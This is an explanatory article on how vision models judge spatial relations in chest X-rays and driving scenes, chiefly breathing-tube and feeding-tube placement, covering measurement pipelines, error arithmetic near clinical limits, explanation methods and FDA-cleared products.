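# Vision models in medical imaging and driving where spatial and contextual relations decide the outcome

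## Images whose meaning depends on how objects relate

Vision models are computer programs that take in images and return a label, a measurement or a description. Hospitals use them on X-rays and CT scans, and car makers use them to find people, vehicles and signs on the road. Much of this work is finding objects, but in some images a model can find every object and still not answer the question, because the answer depends on how the objects relate to one another.

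*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Endotracheal Tube Position and X-ray Image Classification* (Lakhani, 2017) includes two chest X-rays that show the same objects in different relative positions. Both show an endotracheal tube, a breathing tube that runs through the mouth into the windpipe, and the carina, where the windpipe divides into the two main airways. In one image, the tip of the tube is 4 cm above the carina, and staff can leave it in place. In the other, the tip has reached the opening of the right main airway. Air then goes mainly into one lung, which can overinflate while the other collapses, so someone has to pull the tube back.

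Two frames from a car's forward camera can each show one pedestrian, one lane and one kerb but require different responses. The car should brake if the pedestrian is standing in the lane ahead, and drive on if they are standing on the pavement beside it. US regulation makes the same distinction. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, the definition of automatic emergency braking covers road users "in or near the path of a vehicle". The final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), requires braking when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent and includes two tests for braking without cause. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a summary by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, says that one of these tests uses two vehicles standing outside the car's path, so a car that brakes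 for everything nearby would also fail.

### Kinds of relation

A relation is a fact about two or more things in a scene taken together. In *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020) distinguish perceptual concepts such as "cup", which can apply to a single thing, from relational concepts, which need at least two. Their example is a robot asked for the large cup. It has to find the cups and then compare them, because a cup can only be the large one relative to other cups.

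Most relations also have a direction. *FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) uses the linguistic terms "locatum" for the object whose position we describe and "relatum" for the object we describe it relative to. On the chest film, the tube tip is the locatum and the carina is the relatum. Doctors call the relatum a landmark when it is a fixed point of the anatomy, as the carina is.

English has many words for how objects relate. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) presents a dataset covering 66 types of spatial relation, including "under" and "facing". Premsri and Kordjamshidi use a much shorter list of distance, direction and containment. Describing tubes in medical images and scenes in traffic also requires path and context.

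Distance is the simplest spatial relation. For example, the tip of a tube may lie 4 cm from the carina. Distance can be given as a number or a rough word such as "near", but a clinical rule usually requires the number.

Saying which side a finding is on means giving a direction, as when fluid has gathered around the left lung but not the right. Words for direction cover a range of angles. A ball slightly to the left of straight ahead still counts as "in front", and Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept anything within 90 degrees either way in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*

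Containment is whether one thing lies inside another. A small dense spot may call for a scan if it is inside the lung, but it may be a mole if it is in the skin of the chest.

A path is the route something takes, together with what it passes and where it ends. A nasogastric tube, which carries food or drains fluid, should run from the nose down the gullet and end in the stomach. In traffic, the relevant part of the path is often in the future. A car 1.8 metres wide will miss a person standing two metres to the side of its centre line. If the person walks towards that line at one metre a second and the car arrives in two seconds, the car will hit them, although a single frame may look the same in both cases.

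Context is a rule or signal that changes what an object means, so interpreting an image can require knowing the rule as well as measuring what is in the picture. A red arrow for a turning lane requires cars in that lane to stop, but not cars in the next lane. A stopped school bus requires an approaching driver to wait only when its signals are on and the law applies to that driver.

### Left, right and the reference frame

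"Left" only has meaning relative to a viewpoint. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a ball, a car and a woman looking on. The ball is behind the car from the camera's position, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right from the car's own. The viewpoint from which we judge "left", "above" or "in front" is called the reference frame, and it may be the image, the patient, the car or another person. Straight-line distance and containment are the same in every frame, but which side an object is on depends on the frame.

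Radiology images are conventionally displayed as if the viewer were facing the patient, so the patient's right side appears on the left of the image. WFSA's *Technical Aspects, a Standard Interpretation*, a tutorial for anaesthetists, describes the chest film as "displayed in reverse" and tells readers to look for the "L" or "R" marker first. It adds that some examiners have tried to trick students by showing them a back-to-front film of a patient with dextrocardia, a heart that points to the right. The reversal makes the heart look normal, and only the marker shows that the film is the wrong way round.

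The convention makes some questions about left and right ambiguous. From the patient's point of view, the liver is normally to the right of the stomach, but on a standard image it appears on the left. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish two standards of correctness, one based on the image as shown and the other on the usual anatomy. Anyone who tests a model on left and right has to choose which standard to use.

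Confusing left and right on X-rays has harmed patients. *Knowing right from left on X-rays* (Fabian, 2005) explains how this happens. The two sides of the body are near mirror images, and a viewer can look at a transparent film from either surface, so a left foot seen from the front of the film looks like a right foot from the back. Digital images allow the same error because software can flip them. On a chest X-ray, the heart's position usually shows which side is which, but not in the rare people whose organs are mirrored. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* describes the case of a premature baby with air trapped around a lung. The film had no side marker, the doctors opened the wrong side of the chest, and the baby died.

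For CT scans the file itself can carry the frame. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), part of the standard format for medical images, ties the axes to the patient's body: for humans, *x* increases towards the patient's left, *y* towards the back and *z* towards the head. An older version tied them to the equipment, and NEMA retired it because it left ambiguities. Each slice comes with the position *S* of its upper left pixel, the directions *X* and *Y* of its rows and columns, and the spacing Δ between pixels in millimetres. The pixel in column *i* and row *j* then lies at

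*P* = *S* + *i* Δ*i* *X* + *j* Δ*j* *Y*

A program can compare the *x* values of two organs to determine which lies further to the patient's left, regardless of how a screen displays the slice. Exporting the slice as an ordinary picture file usually discards this position information, leaving the program with only the pixels.

### Three ways to build a system

Some systems locate the objects and compute the relation between them geometrically. Kara, Akers and Chang (2021), in *Identification and Localization of Endotracheal Tube on Chest Radiographs*, chain three neural networks. The first estimates the carina's position on the whole film, and the software crops the image around that point. The second detects whether the crop contains a tube. If it does, the third locates the tube tip and gives a more exact position for the carina, and the distance between them follows from Pythagoras' theorem.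 Oliver, Renou and colleagues (2023), in *Image augmentation and automated measurement of endotracheal-tube-to-carina distance on chest radiographs*, use a network to draw a box around each of the two points, then measure the distance between the boxes' centres and convert it from pixels to centimetres. Their program classifies the tube as too low if the distance, minus an allowance for uncertainty, is under 2 cm.

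This design expresses the relation as an explicit number, so a person can check that the marks sit on the tip and the carina, measure the gap, and ask whether the threshold is right. The number can still be inaccurate. According to the WFSA tutorial, an X-ray slightly magnifies whatever lies far from the plate, so distances on the film differ slightly from those in the body. The design is also laborious, since Kara and colleagues needed positions marked by hand on 7,396 images. Such a system contains only the relations that its builders thought to include.

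Some products identify structures in an image without assessing whether they are correctly positioned. The US FDA (2026) cleared software from GE HealthCare that highlights a feeding tube, its tip, the airways and the diaphragm but takes no measurements. The person reading the image judges whether the tip is in the right place. GE's earlier product for breathing tubes marks the tip and the carina and also reports the vertical distance between them.

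A second approach is to train one network to classify images directly. Lakhani took chest films that radiologists had sorted into "low" and "satisfactory", shrank each to 256 by 256 pixels, and trained the network until its outputs matched the labels. Lakhani cropped the films by hand around the windpipe but did not mark the tip or the carina. If such a network represents the distance between them at all, it does so somewhere in its activations, the thousands of unlabeled intermediate numbers between input and output. A person can read the network's classification and score, but not the spatial relation behind them.

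The advantage is that the labels take little effort to produce and the network can pick up cues that no engineer would have listed. Some of those cues will be shortcuts, which go along with the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. If most of the badly placed tubes in a collection came from one ward, whose portable machine prints a tag in the corner of the film, a network could score well by reading the tag. Training techniques also need care. Lakhani added mirrored copies of the films, which is harmless when the task is to judge how high the tube sits, because mirroring doesn't change its height. If the task depended on telling the left lung from the right, mirrored copies would teach the network to ignore the difference it should learn.

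The most recent approach is to ask a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. This approach is appealing largely because nobody has to train a new network for each relation. In a common design, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these and the question to produce a reply word by word. Wolf and colleagues give such models a CT slice and ask questions like "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" The researchers compute the correct answer from the centres of the two organs.

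A VLM's reply states a relation in plain words, which a person can check against the image, but the reply doesn't reveal how the model arrived at it. The model's activations may encode where the kidney and stomach lie in this slice, or the model may have relied on training texts about where kidneys usually lie. The reply would be the same in both cases. If the user asks for a reason, the model generates more text, which may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

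### Heatmaps, attributions and faithfulness

A doctor judging one film uses an explanation to decide whether to accept that particular output. Oliver and colleagues trace the tube on the film partly so that intensive care doctors can see at once whether the prediction is sound. An engineer or regulator approving a whole system needs to know whether the model used the distance to the carina or the tag in the corner, because a model that relied on the tag could fail at a hospital that doesn't use one. A good score on past images doesn't show which it used. Reviewers can check a measured distance, but a single network or a VLM provides no such intermediate result, so they often turn to methods that try to reconstruct the reasons afterwards.

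Most of these methods produce attributions, which are numbers for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Some methods cover a patch of the image with grey and run the model again. If the score for "too low" drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the patch gets an attribution of 0.5. Other methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For a model that only adds up weighted pixels, attributions are easy to define once a blank image has been chosen for comparison. Each pixel gets its weight times its difference from the blank, and the attributions add up to the change in the score. Deep networks do not just add up weighted inputs, so there is no single correct way to divide the score among the pixels, and two reasonable methods can give different numbers for the same image.

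A heatmap, also called a saliency map, shows attributions as colours on top of the image, typically with red for the parts that are said to have influenced the output most. It is much quicker to read than a table of 65,000 pixel values. Many methods work on a coarse grid and then smooth the result, so the coloured patches can look more exact than the calculation behind them. On a chest X-ray showing a breathing tube, a heatmap might have one warm patch at the tip of the tube and another at the carina. The colours mark these two places but don't show whether the model compared their positions, though a viewer will naturally conclude that it did.

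Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, which is easy to confuse with how sensible the explanation looks. If the network from the ward example relies on the tag, a heatmap that highlights the tube tip will look sensible to a radiologist but be unfaithful. The reviewer needs the heatmap that highlights the empty corner, even though it will look absurd. Researchers usually test faithfulness by intervention. If an explanation attributes much of the output to the carina, then covering the carina should change the output. The result is hard to interpret, though, because a film with a grey square in the middle of the chest resembles nothing in the training data, and the square itself may change the output.

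## Breathing tubes: measuring the distance to the fork of the windpipe

Doctors judge a breathing tube's position mainly by the distance from its tip to the carina, the fork of the windpipe. Kara and colleagues give the commonly cited rule that the tip should sit about 5 cm above the carina. A distance of 3 to 7 cm is acceptable, and a tube outside that range needs attention.

### Too deep, too shallow

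*Position Classification of the Endotracheal Tube with Automatic Segmentation of the Trachea* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the harms of placing a tube too deep or too shallow. A tube so deep that it feeds mainly one lung raises the risk of death, and it can injure that lung through pressure and lower the patient's blood oxygen. A tube that is too shallow can come out by accident when the patient's head moves, send the voice box into spasm, or let fluid into the lungs, which causes pneumonia. In Jung and colleagues' collection from a Seoul emergency centre, 277 of the 1,094 films with a tube showed the tip outside the 3 to 7 cm range.

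Other researchers use different limits. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Endotracheal Tube and Carina on Portable Supine Chest Radiographs*, accept a distance of 2 to 7 cm, because a common rule for how far to insert the tube leaves the tip less than 2.5 cm from the carina. Oliver and colleagues use only a lower limit of 2 cm, and concede that no study has shown it to be better than another. Infants need shorter distances. *Concordance Between Anthropometric Formula Predictions and Chest Radiograph-Confirmed Endotracheal Tube Depth*, a 2026 study of 115 young infants in Saudi Arabia, defines the ideal distance as 0.5 to 2.0 cm. In just over half of the infants, the tube tip was outside that range on the first X-ray.

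The distance also changes when the patient's neck bends, because the tip moves deeper as the chin drops towards the chest and higher as the chin lifts. Tsai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Determining Carina and Clavicular Distance-Dependent Positioning of Endotracheal Tube*, cite criteria by Goodman that put the ideal tip about 50 mm above the carina with the head level and allow about 20 mm of movement when the neck bends either way. A tube at 50 mm therefore moves to about 30 mm with the chin down and 70 mm with the chin up, which matches the width of the range the rule allows.

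The same reading can therefore indicate a safe or a dangerous tube position, depending on how the neck was bent. If a film taken with the chin down shows the tip 40 mm above the carina, the tube is at its deepest and can only rise. With the chin up, a tube at 40 mm may drop to 20 mm when the head is level and reach the carina when the chin is lowered. For this reason, Tsai and colleagues noted whether the jaw lay above the lowest neck vertebra on each film, and had their software locate the inner ends of the collarbones as well as the tip and the carina.

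Intensive care patients usually lie down or half sit while staff X-ray them with a portable machine, and the images are poorer than those from an X-ray department. Doctors rated only 13% of Oliver and colleagues' films acceptable. If the patient is turned or the beam comes in at an angle, the shadows of the tube's tip and the carina shift relative to each other. Magnification can also make a tube that is too deep look correctly placed. With the source 100 cm from the detector and the windpipe 10 cm in front of the detector, distances in the windpipe appear 100/90, or about 1.11, times their real size. A tube 28 mm above the carina then appears to be 31 mm above it and passes a 30 mm minimum. GE's breathing-tube product does not correct for magnification, patient rotation or tube rotation, according to the FDA summary republished on Innolitics' website.

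### From two points to a verdict

Software that measures the distance has to find the tip and the carina, convert pixels to millimetres, subtract, and compare the result with the limits.

Manufacturers make the tube visible on X-rays, so people find its tip easily. Two intensive care doctors who marked the same 200 films for Oliver and colleagues differed by only 1.8 mm on average. Software has more trouble with the tip. Kara and colleagues' network located it less accurately than the carina, and they suspect this is because a tube can end in many places and looks like other devices. Intensive care films often also show feeding tubes, monitor wires and lines into veins. On one film, Oliver and colleagues' software merged the breathing tube with an overlapping stomach tube when it grouped bright points, and it needed a further step to separate them. A program that follows the wrong tube can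 misplace the tip by many centimetres.

The carina is harder for people to locate because it is a faint edge between air and soft tissue, and the same two doctors differed by 5.8 mm on its position. Mao and colleagues found that the heart's shadow can cover the carina and that life-support equipment can blur the tip. But the carina lies in much the same place in most patients, so a network can estimate its position roughly and then refine the estimate. In Kara and colleagues' chain, the median carina error fell from 11.0 to 4.6 mm after the software cropped the film around its first estimate. The later networks depend on that estimate, though, and a bad one could leave the tip outside the crop.

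To convert pixels to millimetres, the program reads the pixel spacing from the image file. Programs usually shrink a film before giving it to a network, and they have to increase the spacing in proportion. A film 3,000 pixels tall with 0.14 mm pixels covers 420 mm. If the program shrinks it to 512 pixels, each new pixel covers 0.82 mm, and a gap of 61 pixels is 50 mm. If the program still used the old spacing, it would report 8.5 mm, and staff would soon notice the error. A 10% error in the spacing is more dangerous, because a report of 31 mm for a tube at 28 mm looks normal.

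The program must track whether the tube's tip is above or below the carina, as well as how far away it is. A program that measured only distance would classify a tube as safe whether its tip was 35 mm above the carina or 35 mm past it, in the lung. The summary the FDA published for one alert product lists a tip below the carina as a separate reason for an alert.

Whether software flags a tube as misplaced depends on the range of distances it accepts. Tsai and colleagues' network located the tube's tip and the carina with average errors of 3.0 mm and 2.4 mm. They then tried several ranges and compared the results with the consensus of three physicians. With a range of 30 to 70 mm, the software caught 5 of the 14 tubes that the physicians considered misplaced. With 20 to 55 mm, it caught 10, and when the tip also had to lie below the level of the collarbones, it caught 13. The test was very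 small, but the measurements were the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from changing the rule.

Physicians do not all apply the same rule either. Tsai and colleagues scored their software on how well it ranked misplaced tubes above well-placed ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 against the consensus of the three physicians, but 0.72 on 103 other films that were each judged by one physician. Some of that drop may reflect inconsistency among the physicians, since nobody marked the tip or carina on the second set to check their judgments.

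### Why a good average hides the risk near a limit

Suppose a program's errors along the windpipe have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 3 mm for the tip and 4 mm for the carina. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, and the standard deviation of the distance is

√(3² + 4²) = 5 mm

Assume also that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. A tube truly at 32 mm is only 0.4 standard deviations inside the 30 mm limit, so the program measures it below 30 mm about 34% of the time and raises a false alarm. A tube at 50 mm is four standard deviations from either end of the 30 to 70 mm range, so its measurement falls outside that range about once in 16,000 films.

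The program is just as likely to overestimate the distance, which is the dangerous error. It measures a tube truly at 28 mm as above 30 mm about 34% of the time, and then gives no warning. Among 100 patients, 90 with tubes at 50 mm and ten with tubes at 28 mm, it would get practically all of the 90 right but miss three or four of the ten. A buyer who saw only its average error of 4 mm or its accuracy of about 97% could not tell that it misses about a third of the misplaced tubes.

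Tubes near the limit are also common. According to the radiologists' reports in Kara and colleagues' data, a quarter of the tubes were 3.0 cm or less above the carina, and half were between 3.0 and 5.3 cm.

A safety margin reduces misses but causes more false alarms. If the program flags every tube it measures below 35 mm, it misses the tube at 28 mm only about 8% of the time but flags the acceptable tube at 32 mm about 73% of the time. With a 5 mm error, no margin works well for infants, because even a tube in the exact middle of the 0.5 to 2.0 cm range would measure outside it about 13% of the time.

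### Four systems from 2021 to 2023

Newer methods have appeared since, but the published results for these four systems are detailed enough to compare average error with how well each system detected misplaced tubes. Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that a system flags, and specificity is the share of the other films that it correctly does not flag.

Kara and colleagues trained and tested their three networks on 17,050 films from one Boston hospital. The system was 97% accurate at detecting whether a tube was present. Its median error in measuring the distance was 6.0 mm, but a quarter of the errors were above 11.4 mm, enough to make a tube at 20 mm look acceptable. The study did not report sensitivity or specificity for misplaced tubes, so it does not show how many dangerous tubes the system would catch.

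Mao and colleagues' detector locates the tube and the fork as whole objects, as well as the two points. If its confidence in the tip is low, it uses the lower end of the box around the tube. On 1,870 portable films from a Taiwanese hospital, the average distance error was 5.3 mm, and 88.8% of the system's judgements of tube position were correct. Sensitivity was lower, at 70%. Of the 442 tubes outside the 2 to 7 cm range according to the doctors' marks, the system flagged 311, passed 126 as suitable and failed to measure five. Specificity was about 95%. On 150 further films, it flagged 26 of 34 misplaced tubes.

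The same results show that the bell curve underestimates how often large errors happen. In the worked example, an error above 20 mm should happen about once in 16,000 films, but Mao and colleagues' system failed to get within 20 mm of the doctors' distance on 3.6% of films. A program sometimes marks the wrong object or fails to find the carina, and then it can misclassify even a tube at 50 mm.

Jung and colleagues' classifier judges the tube's position without calculating a distance. One network outlines the windpipe and the tube. A second network receives the film with these outlines as extra layers and classifies it as showing no tube, a tube that is too shallow, a properly placed tube or a tube that is too deep. A doctor can check the outlines, but not how the second network used them to classify the film. On 1,389 test films, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.894 and a specificity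 of 0.930 for tubes that were too deep, and a sensitivity of 0.844 and a specificity of 0.921 for tubes that were too shallow.

Despite those figures, most of the classifier's alerts were wrong. It caught 42 of the 47 test films in which the tube was too deep, but its specificity of 0.930 means it also raised about 94 false alarms on the other 1,342 films, so fewer than one in three of its "too deep" alerts were right. For "too shallow", about one in five were right. Jung and colleagues attribute the low precision to tubes near the limits, as the misplaced tubes were on average only about 10 mm outside the range. Misplaced tubes are also rare, so a small error rate on the many other films produces more alerts than the real cases do.

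CarinaNet, the program by Oliver and colleagues, had the clearest test at a new site. They trained it on films from the island of Réunion and tested it on 200 films from the Boston collection that Kara and colleagues had used. The average distance error was 8.9 mm on the Boston films and 9.0 mm on the Réunion films, so the program was no less accurate at the new site. The two doctors differed by 6.0 mm on the Boston films, which limits how precisely anyone can measure such a program's error.

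CarinaNet also adjusts its safety margin to each film. The network gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for each point, and the program takes the lower of the two as *C*. It then calculates the allowance that it subtracts from the measured distance, in centimetres:

*U* = 0.1 + 4.2 e^(−3.3*C*)

With a confidence of 0.9, the allowance is 0.3 cm, so a tube measured at 2.5 cm passes the 2 cm limit. If the confidence drops to 0.5, the allowance rises to 0.9 cm and the program flags the same measurement. On one film without any breathing tube, CarinaNet still reported a tube tip, but with an allowance of 3.3 cm, a sign that the doctor should not trust the result.

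A clinician reading films alone had a sensitivity of 0.76 for low tubes and a specificity of 0.99, while the program CarinaNet had 0.85 and 0.87. When Oliver and colleagues counted a tube as low if either had called it low, sensitivity was 0.91 and specificity was 0.87. Compared with the clinician alone, this reduced missed tubes from eight to three but raised false alarms from about 1 to 13 per 100 well-placed tubes. The result is promising for using the program as a second reader, but the clinician never saw its output, and because there were few low tubes, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.97.

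### US clearances and newer evaluations

At least four AI products for assessing breathing tubes on X-rays have US clearance through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. GE Healthcare (2021) announced its product as the first of this kind, and FDAnews' *Qure.ai’s Breathing Tube Placement Software Gains 510(k) Clearance* (2022) reported the next clearance a few months later. The test results below come from the FDA summaries, three of them as republished on the Innolitics site.

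| Product | Clearance | Output | Alert limits | Test result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Critical Care Suite | October 2021 | Tip, carina and vertical distance | None | Distance measurement successful on 98.5% of films | Innolitics |
| Qure.ai qXR-BT | Reported January 2022 | Tip and carina marked on a copy of the film, with a report | None given | Average distance error 1.98 mm on 162 films | Innolitics |
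| Aidoc BriefCase | November 2022 | Alert with a preview image | Under 2 cm or over 5 cm | Sensitivity 86.8%, specificity 92.0% on 921 cases | Innolitics |
| Ever Fortune.AI EFAI ETTXR | February 2025 | Alert only | Under 3 cm or over 7 cm | Sensitivity 89.0%, specificity 93.5% on 940 cases | FDA |

The two alert products can disagree without either making a measurement error. A tube tip 2.5 cm above the fork of the windpipe triggers an alert from Ever Fortune's product but not from Aidoc's, while a tip at 6 cm triggers one from Aidoc's but not from Ever Fortune's. A hospital that switches products therefore also changes its clinical rule. Neither product accounts for the patient's position, although bending the neck can move the tip by more than the difference between the two sets of limits. Neither can detect a tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe, so the absence of an alert does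 not mean that the tube is safe.

Ever Fortune's evaluation is the most recent of the four. Three radiologists judged each case, and a majority found a misplaced tube in 259. Of the other 681 films, 365 had no breathing tube, which makes them easy to classify correctly. The specificity of 93.5% means about 44 false alarms across the 681 films. If all of them were on the 316 films with a well-placed tube, specificity on those films would be 86%. The summary doesn't say how the false alarms were split between the two groups, so readers can't tell how specific the software would be on a ward full of intubated patients.

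Qure.ai's average error is about 2 mm, much smaller than those of the three research systems that measure the distance, though the systems were tested on different films. If its errors followed a bell curve, it would still measure a tube 32 mm from the fork as closer than 30 mm about one time in five.

Research systems find breathing tubes almost perfectly but judge their position less reliably. *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 studies of tubes and lines on chest films. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, systems scored about 0.99 or higher at detecting a breathing tube in adults, but between 0.73 and 0.99 at judging its position. They did better when researchers counted only critical errors, with sensitivities of 94% to 100%. That fits the arithmetic above, since a tube deep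 in one lung is far from the limit. In one of the studies, a commercial product raised clinicians' accuracy on critical misplacements from 79.3% to 89.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the models do not perform well enough for clinical use.

Some results from new settings are better. The 2025 protocol *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray…* describes a Taiwanese trial of alerts. The model behind the alerts outlined tubes almost as well at a second hospital branch as at the main one. Its overlap with human outlines was 0.839 at the second branch and 0.854 at the main one, where 1 is a perfect match.

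More general systems now also use the landmark-and-distance method. *RadAgents* (2025) describes AI agents that read chest X-rays using other programs. For a breathing tube, one program outlines the tube, another outlines the windpipe and carina, and a short script measures the distance and applies a threshold. The agents can therefore return a number that a doctor can check, but this method has every source of error in the older pipeline.

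*CARE-X* (2026) describes a vision-language model for radiology that instead detects the device and then classifies its placement as normal or abnormal. GPT-5.1 extracted the labels from radiology reports, so they depend on what distance each radiologist considered acceptable. The paper reports difficulty balancing sensitivity against specificity. Better image recognition alone would not remove that difficulty, because a tube 2.5 cm from the fork can be called normal in one report and abnormal in another.

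The newest clearance of a tube-position product is for GE's feeding-tube software, dated 14 April 2026 in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

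## Feeding tubes: following a path and finding where it ends

Checking that a feeding tube is safely placed requires following its path, because no single distance is enough. A nasogastric tube should end in the stomach, ideally with its tip about 10 cm below the point where the gullet meets the stomach. The gullet lies behind the windpipe, so on a frontal X-ray a tube in the upper chest looks much the same in either. At the carina, where the windpipe divides, a tube in the gullet continues down the midline, while a tube in the windpipe has to turn into one of the two main airways, usually the right one because it is wider and steeper.

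A reader therefore has to follow a thin line past the carina, through the diaphragm (the sheet of muscle under the lungs) and into the stomach. Chhetri, Suthar and Parekh (2026), in *Radiological Confirmation of Enteral Feeding Tube Placement Before Initiating Enteral Nutrition*, recommend checking the tube's whole course, because a film that cuts off part of it can miss a wrong turn or the tip.

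Even with its tip in the stomach, a tube may be unsafe to use because it may have coiled in the gullet on its way down. The tube also has openings along its side. Schueremans and Hustings (2025), in *Reporting Nasogastric Tube 'in the Stomach' Is Not Enough*, warn that the patient can still inhale fluid if these openings lie above the junction of gullet and stomach. Chhetri and colleagues include an example film in which the tip is in the stomach but the side opening is level with the junction. They advise pushing the tube in at least another 5 cm before feeding.

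### Feeding into a lung

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Pilot Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Nasogastric Tube Verification* that 2–4% of insertions place the tube in an airway. Chhetri and colleagues cite a review of 9,931 insertions in which 1.9% did. Of those misplaced tubes, 18.7% led to a pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air collecting around the lung, and at least five patients died.

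The tube can injure the lung, and feeding through it adds the risk of pneumonia and respiratory failure. Giving medicines through it may also be dangerous. *Improving Outcomes Through Radiologic Verification* (Kumar, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a 75-year-old man who received medicines through a new tube that lay in his right lung. His heart then stopped, and staff needed about 15 minutes to restart it. He survived but remained dependent on a ventilator. He was already seriously ill, so the case cannot prove that the medicines caused the arrest.

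The NHS, the UK's public health service, classes feeding through a misplaced tube as a "never event", meaning that staff should always be able to prevent it. *Are radiology residents safe to report feeding nasogastric (NG) tubes* (Chew, McGuire and colleagues, 2026) reports 270 such events between 2014 and 2023. Misread X-rays are a leading cause, accounting for 14 of 31 events in the year to March 2022, according to figures cited in *Deep Learning–Based Localization and Detection of Malpositioned Nasogastric Tubes* (Wang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024).

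Chew and colleagues tested 28 radiology trainees on 20 films. Only ten trainees got every film right, but all 28 recognised both tubes that were in the lung. The trainees made 50 errors in 560 readings. In 46 of them, they judged a well-placed tube to be misplaced. In the other four, they judged a tube safe when it ended at the junction of gullet and stomach. The test was easier than ward work in one respect, because two consultants had chosen the films for their quality. Wang, Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which 16.9% of portable films were too poor to show where the tube was.

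### A verdict or a path

Software can check a feeding tube's position in two ways. A classifier outputs only a label, such as "correct" or "misplaced". A segmentation system marks the tube's pixels and its tip, and a further step assesses the position. People have to trace each tube in the training images by hand, but the doctor gets a line to compare with the X-ray.

Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, built a classifier from Scottish X-rays. Three radiologists sorted 7,081 of them into satisfactory placements, airway placements and other misplacements. The classifier's area under the curve (AUC), the ranking score from the previous section, was 0.98 for airway placements but 0.77 for other misplacements. It classified 47 of the 121 tubes in that last group as satisfactory, and all 47 needed to go in only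 1–3 cm further.

Its other errors suggest that it had learned to judge how high a tube ended better than which organ the tube was in. All five films that it wrongly classed as airway placements came from patients whose surgeons had pulled the stomach up into the chest. Of 28 correctly placed tubes that it classed as misplaced, 22 lay in a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach has slipped above the diaphragm. In most patients, a tube in the stomach is also below the diaphragm, so a model can score well by learning only whether the tube ends below the diaphragm.

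A classifier can also be right for reasons unrelated to the tube. Drozdov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in their network's activations was associated with different facts about each film. The correct label accounted for 58%, while the scanner's manufacturer, the patient's age and the hospital department together accounted for 20%. The department could help predict whether a tube is misplaced. Emergency departments often X-ray patients to check a newly placed tube, while intensive care units mostly do so to follow lung disease. If new tubes are misplaced more often, a network could raise its score for every film that looks like it came from an emergency department, without following the tube. Treatment devices can provide similar shortcuts in other chest X-ray tasks.

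These facts were only weakly correlated with tube position in the Scottish data, so Drozdov and colleagues think they are unlikely to have driven the classifier's results. The correlation could be stronger elsewhere, though, and the classifier did worse when the researchers introduced films from unfamiliar manufacturers, age groups or departments.

Even so, the classifier seems to have helped doctors. Five junior emergency doctors judged 335 films as "feed" or "do not feed". A month later they judged the films again in a new order, with the classifier's probabilities above each one. Their average agreement with the radiologists rose from 0.53 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and their accuracy rose from 69% to 78%. The number of tubes in the airway that they judged safe for feeding fell from five to zero.

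With only five doctors, the rise in agreement was on the edge of statistical significance (P = 0.05). No comparison group read the films twice without help, so practice may explain some of the gain. About four in ten films showed unsafe tubes, far more than doctors would see on a ward. On its own, the classifier missed about 27% of the unsafe tubes. The doctors saw only its probabilities, so they had no path to check when it was wrong.

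### Portable films in Taiwan

In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues trained a system that shows the tube's path, using 5,767 portable X-ray films from a Taipei hospital. One network outlines the tube, its tip, the lungs and the diaphragm, and a second uses the film and these outlines to classify the tube's position. They tested the system on 955 later films from the same hospital and 656 from a branch in another part of Taiwan.

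For misplaced tubes, the AUC was 0.964 at the main hospital and 0.991 at the branch, but both scores are based on very few cases. The main hospital's test films included one misplaced tube and 84 correct ones, so 0.964 means only that the system ranked that one tube as more suspicious than 81 of the 84. The branch had six misplaced tubes. The system caught all seven across the two hospitals, and the published confidence interval for its sensitivity was 100% to 100% because the researchers calculated it by resampling films on which the system had missed nothing. By an exact method, catching six out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. The system also flagged about 15 correct tubes, so roughly two in three alerts were false.

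Results were weaker on a much larger public collection of 30,083 films, 267 of them with misplaced tubes. The AUC fell to 0.839. The system caught 74% of the misplaced tubes, and 16% of its alerts were correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results were weaker partly because the collection includes longer tubes that run past the stomach into the intestine.

The system marked the tip an average of 1.64 cm from its true position at the main hospital and 2.83 cm at the branch. These errors matter because the misplaced tubes that the Scottish classifier accepted as correctly placed were only 1–3 cm too high. The system's outline of the diaphragm also had an overlap of only about 0.43 with the hand-drawn outline, so a doctor could not rely on the display to show which side of the diaphragm the tip was on.

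### The gap between the verdict and the outline

Park, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning based dual stage model for accurate nasogastric tube positioning*, trained a similar two-stage model on 1,799 films from two South Korean hospitals. They report an AUC of 0.9972 for classification, but an overlap of only 65.35% between the model's outlines and the experts'. The overlap figure is an average of 91.52% for the line of the tube and 39.16% for the tip, so the model usually traces most of the tube but often marks its end badly.

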